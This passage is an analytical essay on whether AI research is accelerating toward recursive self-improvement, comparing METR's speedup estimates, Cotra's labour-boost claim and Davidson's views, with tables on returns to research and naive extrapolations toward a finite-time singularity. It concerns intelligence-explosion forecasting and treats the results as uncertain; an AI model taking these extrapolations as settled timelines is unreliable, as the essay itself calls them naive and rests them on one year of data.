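A smaller one-off jump is possible. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic's technical reports had suggested that a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview, caused the rise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see one step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Internal models' scores add points to the trend line, and including the latest of them raised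 the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. These data favour a steeper slope over a single step, but they cover only one year.

Scores can rise faster without AI improving AI. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in public scores in April 2026 to reasoning models, which are a new technique rather than a feedback loop.

Whether the speedup can compound depends on the inputs to Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate. METR's findings bear mainly on one input, the gain in research productivity per index point, which was estimated at 9% when 15% was needed. Davidson, who splits the loop into stages, now thinks more capable models add much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind less about whether extra labour can overcome a shortage of experiments. He concludes that full automation is probably closer than he thought, but an explosion afterwards is only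 moderately more likely.

Cotra's tenfold labour boost can replace the survey figure in the September calculation. The best public score rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026. The last column gives the returns to research, r, needed for the loop to sustain itself.

| Evidence on AI's help | Gain in research effort per point | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey figure used in September: 4 times over 16 points | 9% | 1.8 |
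| Tenfold labour over 20 points, counted in full | 12% | 1.3 |
| Tenfold labour over 20 points, with experiments equally important | 6% | 2.7 |

The middle row overstates the case for an explosion because it combines two incompatible assumptions. Cotra gets a figure as high as ten only by assuming that labour is half of what research needs. On that assumption, ten times the labour produces only about three times the research effort, and the gain per point falls to 6%. Both rows also overstate the gain by treating the whole boost as one year's work. Central estimates of r are close to one, so the loop still seems to fall short, though some of the published ranges extend well above 2.7.

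The estimate of r could change too. If progress came more easily than the growth in research effort can explain, as Davidson suspects, r is higher than people thought. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has more reason to accept this explanation, because the faster progress must then have another cause.

Cotra claims that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A rough version of such an extrapolation starts at twice the old rate of progress and measures further progress by how many years it would have taken at that old rate.

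| What happens next | Pace after a year | Progress in six months | Progress in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jump was temporary | 1 | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| The doubled pace continues | 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| The pace doubles every year | 4 | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| The pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 6.5 | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |

Only the last row produces a finite-time singularity, reaching infinity after about 17 months. But METR's figure is an average over the past year, so the current pace may already be higher. Starting the calculation at three times the old pace shortens the time to just under a year.

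Cotra is right to call this extrapolation naive. The assumption that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress comes from one observed doubling, and AI was probably not the main cause when that doubling began. The extrapolation also holds only if AI takes over the direction of research and experiments don't become the limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

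The evidence so far fits a steady speedup at least as well as the start of a compounding one. The two would be hard to tell apart at first, since after six months they differ by only about 0.2 years of progress, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. After two years, a steady doubled pace would have produced four years of progress, and a pace that doubles every year almost nine.
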